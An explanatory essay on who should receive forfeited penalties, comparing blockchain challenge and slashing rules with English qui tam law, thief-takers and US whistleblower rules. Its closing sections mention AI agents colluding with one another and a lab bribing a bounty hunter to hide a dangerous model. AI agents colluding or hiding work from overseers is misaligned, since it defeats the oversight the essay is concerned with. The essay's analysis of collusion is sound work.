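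Paying everyone costs at least as much as picking one winner at random. If the cost of 1 is 0.6 for finding the fraud plus 0.4 for finishing the challenge, a random draw needs a reward of 30.4, compared with 50 when everyone wins, because only one challenger has to finish. The advantage of paying everyone is that the order of challenges stops mattering, so neither the proposer nor a builder can sell a winning place.

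Lee and colleagues also call the scheme scale-free, meaning that the necessary deposit, cA/(1 − η), depends on the number of accomplices and not on the total number of challengers. In the example, the minimum deposit is 100. As they acknowledge, this holds only while accomplices make up more than a fraction 1 − η of the group. At or below that fraction, r is at its maximum of 1 and the deposit has to cover everybody's costs. A deposit of 200 can't reimburse more than 200 challengers at 1 each, even if they are all honest.

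The result also depends heavily on limiting the number of accounts the proposer controls. With a deposit of 200, no share works once the proposer has more than 40 accounts. These accounts can also join more cheaply than honest challengers, because the proposer already knows about the fraud and doesn't need to search for it. The designer could discourage extra accounts by burning more of the reward as the number of challenges grows, but an attacker could then file many challenges to wipe out what honest challengers earn.

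Bribery is a larger omission. In the model, accomplices are a fixed group, honest challengers always act when the reward covers their costs, and the proposer's gain g doesn't appear. Without any threats, buying the silence of all 30 honest challengers at r = 0.5 would cost more than 3,000, since each could in principle report alone and collect the full 100. But the proposer can threaten to send in its 20 accounts as soon as anyone reports. A lone holdout would then get a twenty-first of the reward, or slightly less than 5. This lowers the price of everyone's silence to about 143, which could be worth paying for a proposer with a large gain to protect.

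The goal of protecting honest challengers from losses also applies only to false claims, but challengers have to search before they know whether a claim is false. With the same split of costs and r = 0.5, each challenger spends 0.6 searching every claim and earns 1.6, net of finishing costs, on each false one, so challengers break even only if at least 37.5% of claims are false. A real system with 50 active challengers would need a far larger deposit or another source of pay.

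Lee and colleagues discuss paying early challengers more. This would discourage people from copying a challenge someone else has already filed, but it would also favour a proposer who prepared its own challenge before publishing the fraud. This head start may become more valuable as rollups replace long disputes with a single short mathematical proof, since the proposer can compute that proof in advance. Lee and colleagues also discuss reimbursing challengers' costs separately. This would reduce the reward challengers need, but the system would have to verify those costs or challengers could inflate them.

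### Giving the remainder to someone else

Giving part of the penalty to a treasury or a victim would put the money to use, but whoever receives it can also join the collusion. If the penalty is 100, r is 0.5, and the proposer is entitled to 40% of whatever the treasury holds, the proposer gets back 20 of the 50 that goes to the treasury. If the people who control the treasury join the deal, the whole penalty can stay within the group. Destroying the money avoids most of this problem, although it may slightly raise the value of the remaining currency, including any that the proposer owns.

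Burning the remainder, however, gives up the support of victims, who can be useful allies. With r at 0.5, a victim who would receive the other 50 has a reason to add to the challenger's reward. If the report also spares the victim more than 30 in further harm, the victim and challenger together would gain more from it than the proposer would lose. In practice, victims often don't know there is a violation to report, so they may not make an offer in time.

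The economic case for burning comes from research on teams. When r is 1, everything the proposer loses goes to the challenger, which economists call a balanced budget. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argues that teams need someone to run incentive schemes that don't balance the budget. Suppose four partners can each put in effort that costs them 20 and adds 40 to the firm's income, which they share equally. A partner who slacks saves 20 and loses only 10 of income, so all four slack. Now suppose an outsider takes the entire income whenever it falls short of 160. If the others are working, a partner who slacks still saves 20 but loses 40, so working is the better choice.

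In principle the partners could agree to destroy the money themselves. But 鵜野 (2024) explains in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of this debate, that nobody would want to do so once the shortfall had happened. The partners would share the money instead, and because they could foresee this, they would slack.

An outsider has no such reluctance, but benefits if the partners fail. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) raises this as a possible reason why such schemes are rare. The outsider gets nothing if everyone works, but could secretly pay one partner 45 to fall slightly short, collect the income of 155 and keep the remaining 110. The other three partners would get nothing. Hiring another outsider to receive the money doesn't solve this, since that person could make the same kind of deal.

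Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, responds with a payment scheme meant to remove the outsider's incentive to cheat. In the version that 鵜野 describes, the partners can see the firm's income and dismiss the outsider if income falls short. This works best when only collusion can cause a shortfall, because if bad luck can also reduce income, the partners can't be sure whom to blame.

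A treasury that keeps forfeited deposits is in much the same position as this outsider. Someone who benefits from the treasury could pay a firm's employee to slip an error into a claim, and the firm would lose its deposit. Burning the deposit by computer code avoids this because no one receives the money. It also avoids the partners' problem if no one can change the code after a violation. A court or a regulator would find it harder to commit to destroying the money, since people can always suggest a better use for it before it is destroyed.

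*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work for people who dislike risk. For them, punishing all but one team member after a bad result can sometimes produce efficient effort without any money leaving the team. Similarly, giving the whole reward to one challenger chosen at random might help against collusion. A coalition with half of the challengers would have an even chance of winning the whole reward, instead of the certain half it would get from an equal split. That risk should worry a cautious proposer more, but it would also put off cautious honest challengers.

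### Delaying the reward or paying for the check

Lee proposes holding the reward until all disputes have ended. This doesn't replace burning part of the penalty, because an accomplice who qualifies under the final rule still collects a reward. It also doesn't stop the proposer from bribing challengers before they file.

A more promising approach is to pay challengers for checking separately from paying them for finding fraud. Mamageishvili and Felten describe a test in which each challenger must compute the correct result, combine it with a private key and a random number from the proposer, and see whether the resulting code falls below a threshold. If it does, the challenger must post a short message. A challenger who hasn't done the computation can't tell whether a message is due, and loses its stake if it gets this wrong.

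Suppose the test requires a message on 10% of claims, a message costs 1 to post and earns 61, and a missing message costs the challenger its stake of 50. If checking costs 5, a diligent challenger makes 1 per claim on average, before the cost of tying up the stake, and a lazy one loses 5. Challengers then have a reason to check even if every claim is true, so the designer could burn nearly all of a proposer's penalty without discouraging challengers from checking.

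The money for this has to come from outside the penalty, since the system pays challengers even when nobody has cheated. The payments average 6.1 per challenger per claim here, and making them larger but rarer would bring that average closer to the 5 that checking costs. The test also leaves challengers free to sell their silence when they find a fraud, and a small r makes that silence cheap. It doesn't work well against accomplices either, because the proposer can compute the same code as each challenger and could tell a friendly one when to post.

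## What do blockchains do with forfeited deposits?

A rollup's proposer forfeits its deposit for posting a false result. A *fraud proof* shows that the result is false. Usually, the proposer and a challenger split the disputed computation into smaller and smaller pieces until they disagree about a single step, which the main blockchain can run itself. *Slashing* applies to validators, the computers that vote on what enters the main ledger. Each validator locks up a stake and loses some of it if it signs contradictory votes. The two signatures prove the offence, so there is no long dispute. In both cases the designers have to decide who gets the forfeited money, and the challenger's share ranges from 1% to 100%.

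### Arbitrum: 1% for defenders

Arbitrum posts its results to Ethereum, and its dispute system, BoLD, has run there since February 2025. Arbitrum requires a proposer to deposit 3,600 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), or about $9 million at the October 2024 price its documentation uses. A dispute that reaches the last step requires two more deposits from each side, of 555 and 79 ETH. The losers forfeit all their deposits. Defenders share 1% of the forfeited deposits in proportion to what each put up, and the rest goes to Arbitrum's governing organisation, a DAO whose token holders vote on spending. The Arbitrum Foundation also refunds defenders' transaction fees.

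A proposer who flagged itself and collected the whole bounty would forfeit 4,234 ETH and recover 42 ETH, a loss of 99%. Opening more accounts wouldn't increase the bounty, which depends on the amount deposited, not the number of defenders. The accomplice would also have to pass an identity check, and the DAO would have to vote for the payment.

Arbitrum says it keeps the share low partly because attackers might post both sides' deposits, and partly because defenders who could keep everything they seized would waste resources racing each other to make every move. BoLD also determines which final result is correct without classifying every move as honest or malicious, so the code doesn't automatically identify whom to reward.

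In the last section's example, a 1% share was too small to pay for checking because a check was assumed to cost 5% of the penalty. Checking costs far less than that on Arbitrum. Anyone who runs an Arbitrum node already verifies results, and the 1% share is 42 ETH, or about $108,000. Even a defender who supplied all 4,234 ETH alone for two weeks would give up only about 5 ETH in interest at 3% a year.

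However, the bounty pays nothing while nobody attacks. Arbitrum mainly expects users to defend their own money on the system. It also proposes paying the active proposer an annual fee of roughly 3–4% of the deposit. This is outside funding, but it pays for locking up money, not for checking. Arbitrum mentions attention tests as a possible later addition.

The size of the deposit reflects the cost of delay. A dispute can hold up every withdrawal for an extra week, which costs users about $3.3 million in interest on $3.4 billion at 5%. A thief who took everything would gain around 370 times the proposer's deposit. The thief could offer a challenger a bribe larger than any share of the deposit, so Arbitrum's safety depends on letting anyone challenge.

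### Bribing the messenger

An attacker could leave the challengers alone and pay block builders to keep a challenger's moves out of Ethereum's ledger. Arbitrum's *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* works out what this would cost. Suppose a defender with a budget of D needs to make N moves within T blocks. It can offer builders D/N for each move, and the attacker has to match that offer in T − N + 1 blocks to make the defender run out of time. The attacker therefore needs a budget of at least

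D(T − N + 1)/N.

A week contains about 50,000 blocks and a defence takes at most about 60 moves, so the attacker needs about 832 times the defender's budget. If the attacker could steal $10 billion and was willing to spend that much, defenders would need $12 million. About 2% of blocks come from validators who use default software and include the transactions with the highest fees. This makes censorship more expensive, so defenders would need only $5.6 million. If around 20 builders could each get a transaction into a block, defenders would need less than $1 million.

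The $108,000 bounty would cover very little of this, so the refund of transaction fees matters more than the 1%. Someone has to examine the refund claims, though, because a defender could pay an inflated fee to a builder it owns and then claim the money back.

### Optimism and Base: the whole bond

In Optimism's design, which Coinbase's rollup Base adopted, each claim in a dispute carries its own bond. If several people counter a false claim, the one who identified the earliest error gets the whole bond. According to Base's specification, honest challengers couldn't afford to take part without this reward.

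The bonds are small because they are meant to cover the cost of answering a claim. They start at 0.08 ETH and rise by about 9.5% with each level of the dispute, reaching 60 ETH at the 73rd. A proposer who answers its own false claim from a second account gets the bond back and loses only transaction fees and some interest. But losing the opening claim to an independent challenger would have cost it only 0.08 ETH. Fraud is deterred mainly because it earns nothing if somebody challenges it, and a larger penalty or a lower r wouldn't change that.

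The system holds payments for seven days, during which its owner can take the money back. In principle the owner could use this power against a proposer that flags itself, although Base included it in case a software error sends bonds to the wrong people.

Base has since moved to Azul, which went live on 28 May 2026, according to Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026). The proposer now submits a result signed by secure hardware. According to Base, a challenger who finds an error disputes it with one short mathematical proof. The proposer can therefore no longer lose a long dispute for payment, but it keeps its head start over other challengers.

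### UMA: half, because of self-flagging

UMA runs an *oracle*, a service that supplies facts about the outside world to programs on a blockchain. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and anyone who disagrees can post an equal one. In the current version, the winner receives half of the loser's bond and UMA keeps the other half.

UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* explains that the winner of a dispute receives only half of the loser's bond so that proposers lose money if they dispute their own proposals. With bonds of 10,000 USDC (a digital dollar), a proposer who does this puts up 20,000, gets back 15,000 and loses 5,000.

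Whether losing half the bond is enough to deter self-flagging depends on the bond's size. The prediction market Polymarket says its bond is usually $750, so self-flagging costs $375. A disputed answer is debated for one to two days, and then UMA's token holders vote, which takes about two more. A trader who would profit from a delay could therefore propose an answer and dispute it through a second account, and might find several extra days worth $375. UMA lets its customers set larger bonds, but warns that these tie up honest proposers' money and may be more than people who want to dispute can afford.

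### Ethereum: a reward equal to the initial penalty

Ethereum used to pay much less for a report than the offender lost. A validator with 32 ETH at stake lost 1 ETH immediately, while the report earned 0.0625 ETH. In *Part 2* of his guide to Ethereum's design on eth2book.info, Benjamin Edgington explains that the designers added the initial penalty to make it "somewhat costly" for validators to slash themselves, though he doubts validators would gain anything by doing so.

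In May 2025, Ethereum raised the maximum stake per validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH and cut the initial penalty to 1/4,096 of the stake, according to Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade*. Without that cut, one mistake could have cost a large validator 64 ETH at once. In *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, mike and barnabé (2023) thought this risk would discourage operators from combining small validators into large ones. Under Ethereum's current specification, the reporter's reward is also 1/4,096 of the stake. On 32 ETH, the penalty and the reward are each about 0.0078 ETH, so someone who reports their own validator can recover the entire initial penalty.

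They would still lose money, because a slashed validator pays penalties for about 36 days of missed duties. These penalties come to 0.05 ETH under mike and barnabé's formula, given the 43.8 million ETH at stake in September 2026 (EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026)). Figment's *Beyond the Basics* gives a similar estimate. In total, the validator loses 0.058 ETH and recovers 0.0078 ETH, or about 14% of the loss. It also gives up about 0.08 ETH that it could have earned in that time.

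A further penalty depends on how many validators commit offences at around the same time. If the offenders hold 1% of all stake, each loses another 3% of its own, and if they hold a third, each loses everything. The reward for reporting doesn't grow with this penalty, so validators that flag themselves recover the smallest fraction of their losses in the most dangerous attacks. When the offenders hold a third of all stake, the reward for reporting each one is about 0.02% of what it loses.

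The protocol burns almost everything else. The reward goes to the validator who puts the evidence in a block, and the person who finds the evidence usually gets nothing. Edgington explains in eth2book.info's *Part 3* that the reward works this way because the validator could steal a report sent to it. Unpaid volunteers do much of the searching, and he thinks there have been enough of them so far. To collect the reward for reporting itself, an operator would have to wait for its own turn to make a block, but with 1% of the stake, its turn would come about every 20 minutes.

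### Polkadot: when other people pay the penalty

On the blockchain Polkadot, people can back a validator with their tokens and share its earnings and penalties. Under the rules in the Web3 Foundation's *Slashing mechanisms*, the reward for reporting an offence is usually limited to 10% of the penalty. The rest used to go to the treasury, according to the developers' note *Slashing with delegation staking*. Since March 2026, forfeited tokens have gone to a permanent common pool, according to Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*.

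A validator that put up less than 10% of the stake itself could profit by reporting its own offence for a 10% reward. Burdges, Habermeier and Cevallos, in *Slashing across eras with NPoS*, recognise that a slashed validator could commit further offences and report itself to recover some of its money. They conclude that the validator's own loss must always exceed the reward.

Suppose a validator has a stake of 1,000,000 tokens, 50,000 of its own and the rest from backers, and is the only one of 100 validators to sign conflicting votes. Under Polkadot's formula, the penalty is 0.09% of the stake, or 900 tokens. The validator loses 45 and its backers lose 855. If an accomplice collected 10% of the penalty, the pair would receive 90 tokens, for a net gain of 45, although the validator would also lose earnings while suspended.

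Burdges and colleagues propose paying at most half of the maximum reward for a first report and calculating rewards only from the minimum stake that validators must supply themselves. They also describe a form of extortion in which someone attracts backers to many validators and then threatens to get them slashed. Polkadot plans to stop slashing backers. In the example, the penalty would then be 45 tokens and the reward 4.5, so a validator that flagged itself would lose 40.5 tokens.

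The table shows how much a party that flags itself and collects the full reward would lose under each rule for every 100 it forfeits. The figures exclude transaction fees and lost earnings.

| System | Who receives the forfeited money | Loss from self-flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | Defenders get 1%, an address controlled by the DAO gets the rest | 99 |
| Optimism, and Base before Azul | Whoever countered the claim | 0 |
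| UMA | The winner and UMA get half each | 50 |
| Ethereum, one offender | The block's maker gets about 14%; burning takes the rest | 86 |
| Ethereum, offenders with a third of all stake | The block's maker gets about 0.02%; burning takes the rest | Almost 100 |
| Polkadot | The reporter gets up to 10%, a common pool gets the rest | 90, or a *gain* of 5 if backers supplied 95% of the stake |

### Who has actually lost a deposit?

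Ethereum has the most detailed record of slashing, most of it accidental. Rated's *Slashings* counted 573 slashed validator keys in 151 incidents up to mid-2026. Edgington attributes almost every case to operators who ran the same signing key on two machines, perhaps as a backup. The one exception he mentions was an attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks from builders to validators.

In one of the larger incidents, 39 validators lost part of their stakes on 10 September 2025. Unlock Blockchain traced this to maintenance at the staking company Ankr and a migration at another, Allnodes, that accidentally created duplicate validators. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* counted only 15 other cases that year.

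Polkadot describes similar mistakes. One operator copied a folder of keys while moving to a new server. Another, on Polkadot's sister network Kusama, left a test machine running with copied keys. Kusama's governing council refused to cancel that penalty. It did cancel the penalty for an operator whose software had crashed, because it didn't consider the error the operator's fault.

These cases show that the rules can detect an offence and take the money. They are weak evidence about deterrence, because someone who duplicates a key by accident has no gain to protect and no reason to bribe anyone. If attacks are rare, the penalties may be working, or attacks may be too difficult or unprofitable for other reasons. There is even less evidence for the rollups' rules, which Arbitrum and Base justify with estimated costs and game theory rather than results from real attacks.

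Ethereum's change in 2025 offers a weak test of self-reporting, since it raised the reporter's reward from about 6% of the initial penalty to all of it. Rated's figures imply 92 slashed keys in the year to mid-2026, compared with 50 the year before. Excluding the 39 from the September accident leaves 53, so there is no sign of a surge in self-reporting. But we wouldn't expect one, because the reward is tiny and self-reporting still loses money.

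Rated also lists the exchange Kraken near the top of both rankings: 108 of its keys were slashed, and it reported 38 slashings. Kraken runs more than 22,000 validators, so it often makes the blocks that contain reports. The rankings don't show who reported whom, so Kraken's place in both isn't evidence that it flagged its own validators.

UMA's disputes are more adversarial. In July 2025, a trader posted 40 answers about a NASCAR race on Polymarket one minute after the finish, with a bond of 750 USDC on each. Other users challenged all 40, objecting that he hadn't waited for the official inspection, although he had the right winner, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute*. Each side had 30,000 USDC in bonds at stake, so whoever won all the disputes would collect 15,000, more than the roughly $10,000 in the market. The challengers may have cared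 about the procedure, but the rule also gave them a good reason to contest a correct answer.

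## How has the law kept informers from profiting from their own offences?

Blockchain code can check whether a result is false, but it can't detect whether the challenger who disproved it is the proposer's friend, something a court can ask about. English law faced this problem more than 500 years ago, when offenders arranged for their friends to sue them.

### Friendly lawsuits

Many medieval and Tudor statutes let any member of the public sue an offender and keep part of the penalty. Lawyers call this a *popular action*, or a *qui tam* action if the informer shares the money with the Crown. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013) traces the idea to 695, when King Wihtred of Kent promised anyone who reported work on the Sabbath half the fine. Under a statute of 1540, anyone who induced a witness to commit perjury owed £10, half to the king and half to the person who sued.

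A verdict in one of these suits blocked all the others, even a suit by the king, so an offender who expected to be sued could ask a friend to sue first. Henry VII's Parliament passed a statute against this, which received royal assent in 1490 according to Wikipedia's *Collusive Actions Act 1488*. Its preamble, reprinted in the Maryland State Archives' *Alexander's British Statutes in Force in Maryland* (1912), also describes how offenders already sued by an honest informer stalled that case by not appearing or by denying the charge. Meanwhile a friend brought a second suit over the same offence, and the offender confessed, went through a sham trial or got the friend to drop the claim. The offender then used the outcome to block the honest suit. Lee's account of rollups describes a very similar trick, in which a dishonest proposer files a rival challenge from a second account.

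With a penalty of £10, if a friend sued and won, the offender lost only the king's £5, because the friend could return the other half. If the friend dropped the claim, the offender paid nothing. Withholding part of the penalty from the challenger therefore gave little protection against collusion.

The new law let an honest informer allege that the earlier suit was collusive. According to the text in the Maryland State Archives, an informer who proved this could recover the penalty as if the earlier suit had never happened, and the offender went to prison for two years. Private agreements to drop a claim no longer stopped a case. But nobody could allege collusion once a jury had decided the point, so a friend may still have been able to protect the offender by deliberately presenting a weak case to a jury. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1768 that the statute had prevented the practice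 "in some measure".

Prison was an important addition. An accomplice can hand back a reward, but can't hand back two years in prison.

Informers also made money by digging up forgotten statutes and threatening to sue people who would rather pay than go to court. They were so unpopular that in 1566 Elizabeth I threatened three months in prison for anyone who joined the mobs attacking them. An act "to redress disorders in common informers", listed in the Maryland State Archives' *Kilty's English Statutes*, followed ten years later. Elizabethan law barred informers from settling with a defendant without the court's consent, according to legal notes in the Maryland State Archives. Anyone who had paid an informer to settle a qui tam suit could also sue to recover the money, which made these payments a much less reliable source of income for informers.

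### Thief-takers

In popular actions, the offender funded the reward. From 1692, the English government also offered rewards that it paid itself. *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022) describes a £40 reward for catching a highway robber and securing a conviction. In 1720 a royal proclamation added £100 for robberies in and around London. The total of £140 was more than three years' expenses for a craftsman's family, although a median of seven people shared each reward.

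Thief-takers charged victims a fee for the return of stolen goods and collected the government's reward for handing over thieves. Because they could have thieves arrested, they also had control over those they left free. The most famous thief-taker, Jonathan Wild, was responsible for prosecuting as many as 150 people between 1714 and 1724. He had probably organised many of the thefts himself, according to History Today's *Execution of the Thief-Taker General*. The authorities hanged him in May 1725.

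In 1754, Stephen McDaniel's gang went further and staged a robbery at Deptford, just outside London. They lured two young men, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, into robbing James Salmon, a member of the gang. The gang planned to have the two men convicted and then share the reward. A court convicted McDaniel, Salmon and two others of conspiracy in 1756.

The gang would have borne none of the penalty under the government's reward formula. The Treasury would have paid the reward, and Kelly and Ellis would have faced the gallows. When an informer can shift the whole penalty onto someone else, staging a crime is profitable whenever the reward exceeds the cost of staging it.

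An offender could also collect a reward openly. In 1730, John Wills helped rob and seriously wound a man in London, then gave evidence against an accomplice, Richard Smith. Wills escaped prosecution and received £30 of the £140 reward, the second-largest share.

Clayton and Shoemaker think historians have paid too much attention to corrupt thief-takers. Few of the 588 recipients they studied earned enough from rewards to live on. The rewards also seem to have done what the government wanted, since over two-thirds more defendants faced trial for highway robbery in London while the £100 reward was in force than when it was not. Some of the increase may reflect more robberies, because the government offered the reward when it thought robbery was rising. But rewards also gave honest thief-takers a reason to exaggerate. In a 1786 trial, a judge complained that a witness had "strained the evidence"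 by swearing that the prisoner tried to escape, which other witnesses disproved. Parliament abolished the £40 rewards in 1818 over concerns that they encouraged perjury and made juries reluctant to convict.

### The False Claims Act

The US still uses qui tam suits under its False Claims Act, and defendants who lose pay three times the damage plus penalties. Under the U.S. Code, the person who sues receives 15–25% of the proceeds if the government takes over the case and 25–30% if it doesn't.

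Suppose a company overcharges the government by $1 million and has to pay $3 million. The informer gets between $450,000 and $900,000. If the company's owner had secretly arranged the suit, the owner would still end up at least $1.1 million worse off, even counting the $1 million from the overcharge. But an employee who planned the fraud could collect the reward while the employer paid the $3 million.

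Under a separate rule, the court may reduce the share of an informer who "planned and initiated" the fraud by as much as it thinks appropriate. An informer convicted of a crime for their role in the fraud gets nothing. Someone who only joined in a fraud that a manager had planned can still receive the full share if they are not convicted. That is probably sensible, since junior participants often have the best evidence.

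Courts rarely seem to reduce shares on this ground. Advocates for Justice's *“Unclean Hands”?* reports that in 1992, four years after Congress added the rule, the government said it had asked for a reduction only once before. The rule may deter planners from coming forward, or it may be hard to prove who planned a fraud.

The procedure also helps against the friendly suits of Henry VII's time. An informer files the complaint in secret and gives the government nearly all the important evidence. The defendant doesn't receive the complaint until the court orders it, usually after at least 60 days, so an offender doesn't get the warning it would need to report itself first. Once somebody has filed, no other private person can sue over the same facts, so an offender who finds out later can't bring its own suit.

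An offender's friend who files first would still block honest informers, but the government can take over the case, and the friend can't drop it without written consent from both the court and the Attorney General. The consent requirement also makes it harder to pay an informer to drop a suit, but a payment made before anyone files is much harder to detect.

Settlements and judgments under the act reached a record $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, over $5.3 billion of it from whistleblowers' suits, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 new suits. At shares of 15–30%, $5.3 billion would bring them roughly $0.8–1.6 billion. But the total includes judgments that the government hasn't collected, such as $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's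 *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Whistleblowers received less money that year, according to the National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026).

### The SEC's rule for planners

The SEC's awards of 10–30% are available only when the sanctions in a case exceed $1 million. Under Rule 21F-16, the SEC calculates both this threshold and the award without counting sanctions against the informant or against any entity whose liability rests substantially on conduct that the informant "directed, planned, or initiated" (eCFR, *Awards to Whistleblowers Who Engage in Culpable Conduct*).

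Suppose an executive plans a fraud at her firm and then reports it. The SEC collects $2 million from her, $40 million from the firm and $10 million from a bank that broke the rules on its own initiative. If all of that counted towards her award, she could receive up to 30% of $52 million, or $15.6 million. Under the rule, only the bank's $10 million counts, so she would get between $1 million and $3 million. If the bank hadn't been involved, she would get nothing.

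The SEC's rule is stricter than the False Claims Act in two ways. Directing, planning *or* initiating the conduct is enough to trigger the exclusion, and the SEC has no discretion to count the excluded money toward an award. But the rule doesn't cover an employee who took part without directing anyone. The SEC can lower that employee's percentage, though not below 10% of what it collects. The SEC reports that it reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or benefited from it.

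The SEC also reduced eight awards because the informant had waited too long to report. Without such reductions, an informant might let a fraud grow to earn a share of a larger fine. The SEC pays nothing if it had already asked the informant about the matter, which stops people from claiming a reward once investigators reach them.

SEC whistleblower awards have recovered from a low in 2025. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports 65 awards totalling more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, more than double the previous year's total.

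### Bradley Birkenfeld

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, pays informants 15–30% of what it collects in large cases. Its rules reduce the award if the informant "planned and initiated" the tax evasion, and deny it if a court convicts the informant for that role.

Bradley Birkenfeld tested the limits of these rules. As a private banker at the Swiss bank UBS, he helped rich Americans hide money from the IRS. He left in 2005 and began telling the US authorities about the business in 2007. But he didn't tell them everything about his largest client, and in 2008 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States. A judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 to settle the criminal case against it. In September 2012, a few weeks after Birkenfeld left prison, the IRS awarded him $104 million, about 13% of what UBS had paid.

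Bradley Birkenfeld's conviction didn't disqualify him from an IRS whistleblower award, because the IRS rules exclude only people convicted for planning and initiating the evasion, and he had joined a business that UBS already ran. The False Claims Act doesn't cover tax fraud, but under its rule he would have received nothing, because it excludes anyone convicted for any role in the offence. The SEC's rules also exclude people convicted of a related crime.

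Birkenfeld profited from reporting an offence he had taken part in, and someone else paid almost all of the financial penalty, much as a Polkadot validator's backers can lose most of the stake. But he can't have joined the scheme to collect this reward, because Congress only introduced the large, guaranteed awards in December 2006, after he had left the bank. A banker who joined a similar scheme today would already know how large the reward for reporting it could be.

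A stricter rule would remove that temptation, but it might also have kept Birkenfeld quiet. UBS's American clients had good reason to hide what they were doing, and only people inside the business could easily explain how it worked. The IRS rules let some participants profit in exchange for evidence that honest outsiders don't have.

### What a formula can't check

The table shows which form of collusion each rule addresses.

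| Rule | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Henry VII's statute | Blocking an honest suit with a friend's suit | Cases a jury has already decided |
| Elizabethan rules on informers | Paying an informer to drop a suit | Payments that both sides keep secret |
| False Claims Act: secret filing | Racing to report oneself | Offenders who learn of the suit some other way |
| False Claims Act: consent to dismissal | Buying silence after a suit begins | Payments before anyone files |
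| False Claims Act: "planned and initiated" | Collecting a reward for one's own scheme | Planners who report through a friend |
| SEC Rule 21F-16 | The same, including schemes run through a firm | Participants who directed nothing, or an untraced friend |
| IRS rules | The same | Convicted participants who didn't plan the evasion |

A payment formula has to treat two accounts alike if they file the same proof, but an investigator can ask who owns the accounts, examine bank records, and question former colleagues about who proposed the fraud. SEC informants can report anonymously through a lawyer, but they must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays them. They also sign their claims under penalty of perjury, so lying about their role can lead to a punishment much larger than the reward.

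These checks don't have to be perfect. With a penalty of 100, the reward of 130 that ruled out bribes also made staged violations profitable. Suppose an identity check catches a fraction d of the pairs who stage them and pays those pairs nothing. Staging a violation then earns them, on average,

130(1 − d) − 100,

which is negative if the check catches more than about 23% of them. If those it catches also pay a fine of 100 for lying, 13% is enough.

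But the check has to catch many more planners when the planner is an employee and the firm pays the penalty. The planner then risks only the fine for lying, so with a fine of 100 the check has to catch about 57% of them. Raising the fine to 1,000 would lower this to about 12%, which is a good reason to have criminal penalties as well as reduced awards.

Modern US awards are far below 130% of the penalty, so an offender can still offer an informant more to stay silent. In the example, an informant with a 30% share earns 30 from reporting, while silence is worth 130 to the offender. The law instead tries to stop informants from selling their silence. The SEC, for example, prohibits companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent people from reporting to it. An offender may also have to pay off several employees who know about the fraud, without being sure who else knows.

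### How common are false and staged reports?

Informers send many useless reports. The two people who sent the SEC so many tips in fiscal 2025 had sent even more, over 14,000, the year before. The SEC also denied awards to 275 people in 2025 and barred five for repeatedly making frivolous claims. These reports waste staff time but rarely harm the accused, because the SEC pays only after a successful case. Under the False Claims Act, an informer who brings a clearly frivolous suit without the government may have to pay the defendant's legal costs.

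The economists Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo defend whistleblower rewards. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites their 2021 work for the view that paying informants a share of fines can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips. This is a good reply to the complaint that rewards mainly attract cranks, but it doesn't show how many informants help create the offences they report, because a staged fraud can also produce a high-quality tip.

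The SEC made 48 awards in fiscal 2025 and reduced four of them, about 8%, because the informant was culpable. Participants in fraud do come forward and get paid, then, but none of these four necessarily joined the fraud for the reward. Planning a fraud in order to report it to the SEC wouldn't be worthwhile for most people, because the case has to bring in more than $1 million, payment can take years, and the planner risks prison. By contrast, the McDaniel gang needed only a staged robbery and a quick conviction. Still, a successful planner who reported through a friend would look like any other successful informant, so low official numbers can't rule out such schemes.

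### Bounties for dangerous AI work

Fine-insured bounties would use private informers to enforce limits on dangerous activities, including reckless AI development. Developers would hold insurance against fines, and whoever exposed a violation would receive a bounty. *The Catches*, from the policy website Extinction Bounties, illustrates a weakness in the scheme with the example of a bounty hunter who discovers that a lab is secretly training a dangerous model. The fine would be $50 million and the bounty $10 million, but the lab offers the hunter $15 million to stay silent.

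Extinction Bounties accepts that such deals could undermine the whole system, but argues that careful legal and economic design can discourage them. It also says that paying only after a conviction would deter baseless accusations. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help with bribes, since a bribed hunter never seeks a conviction.

In the example, if the lab would lose a model worth $100 million on top of the $50 million penalty, it should be willing to pay up to $150 million for silence, 15 times the bounty. Having several hunters with proof would make silence more expensive, but it would take 15 of them, each able to claim the full bounty, to use up the $150 million. Raising the bounty to the full $50 million would reduce that number to three.

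If an insurer pays the $50 million fine, someone at the lab could profit by arranging a violation, having a friend report it and sharing the $10 million reward. An insurer would want to watch its clients closely and refuse to cover deliberate violations, which might make the scheme safer. But once a violation has happened, the insurer also has a reason to buy the hunter's silence for any amount less than the fine.

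### Rewards for AI agents that report collusion

Idowu and colleagues propose applying anti-collusion rules to AI agents that trade or work with one another. One of their models is *leniency*, which competition authorities use against cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. The first firm to confess escapes punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel, while the European Commission fined other members €2.93 billion. (Economists have also tested leniency in laboratory experiments.)

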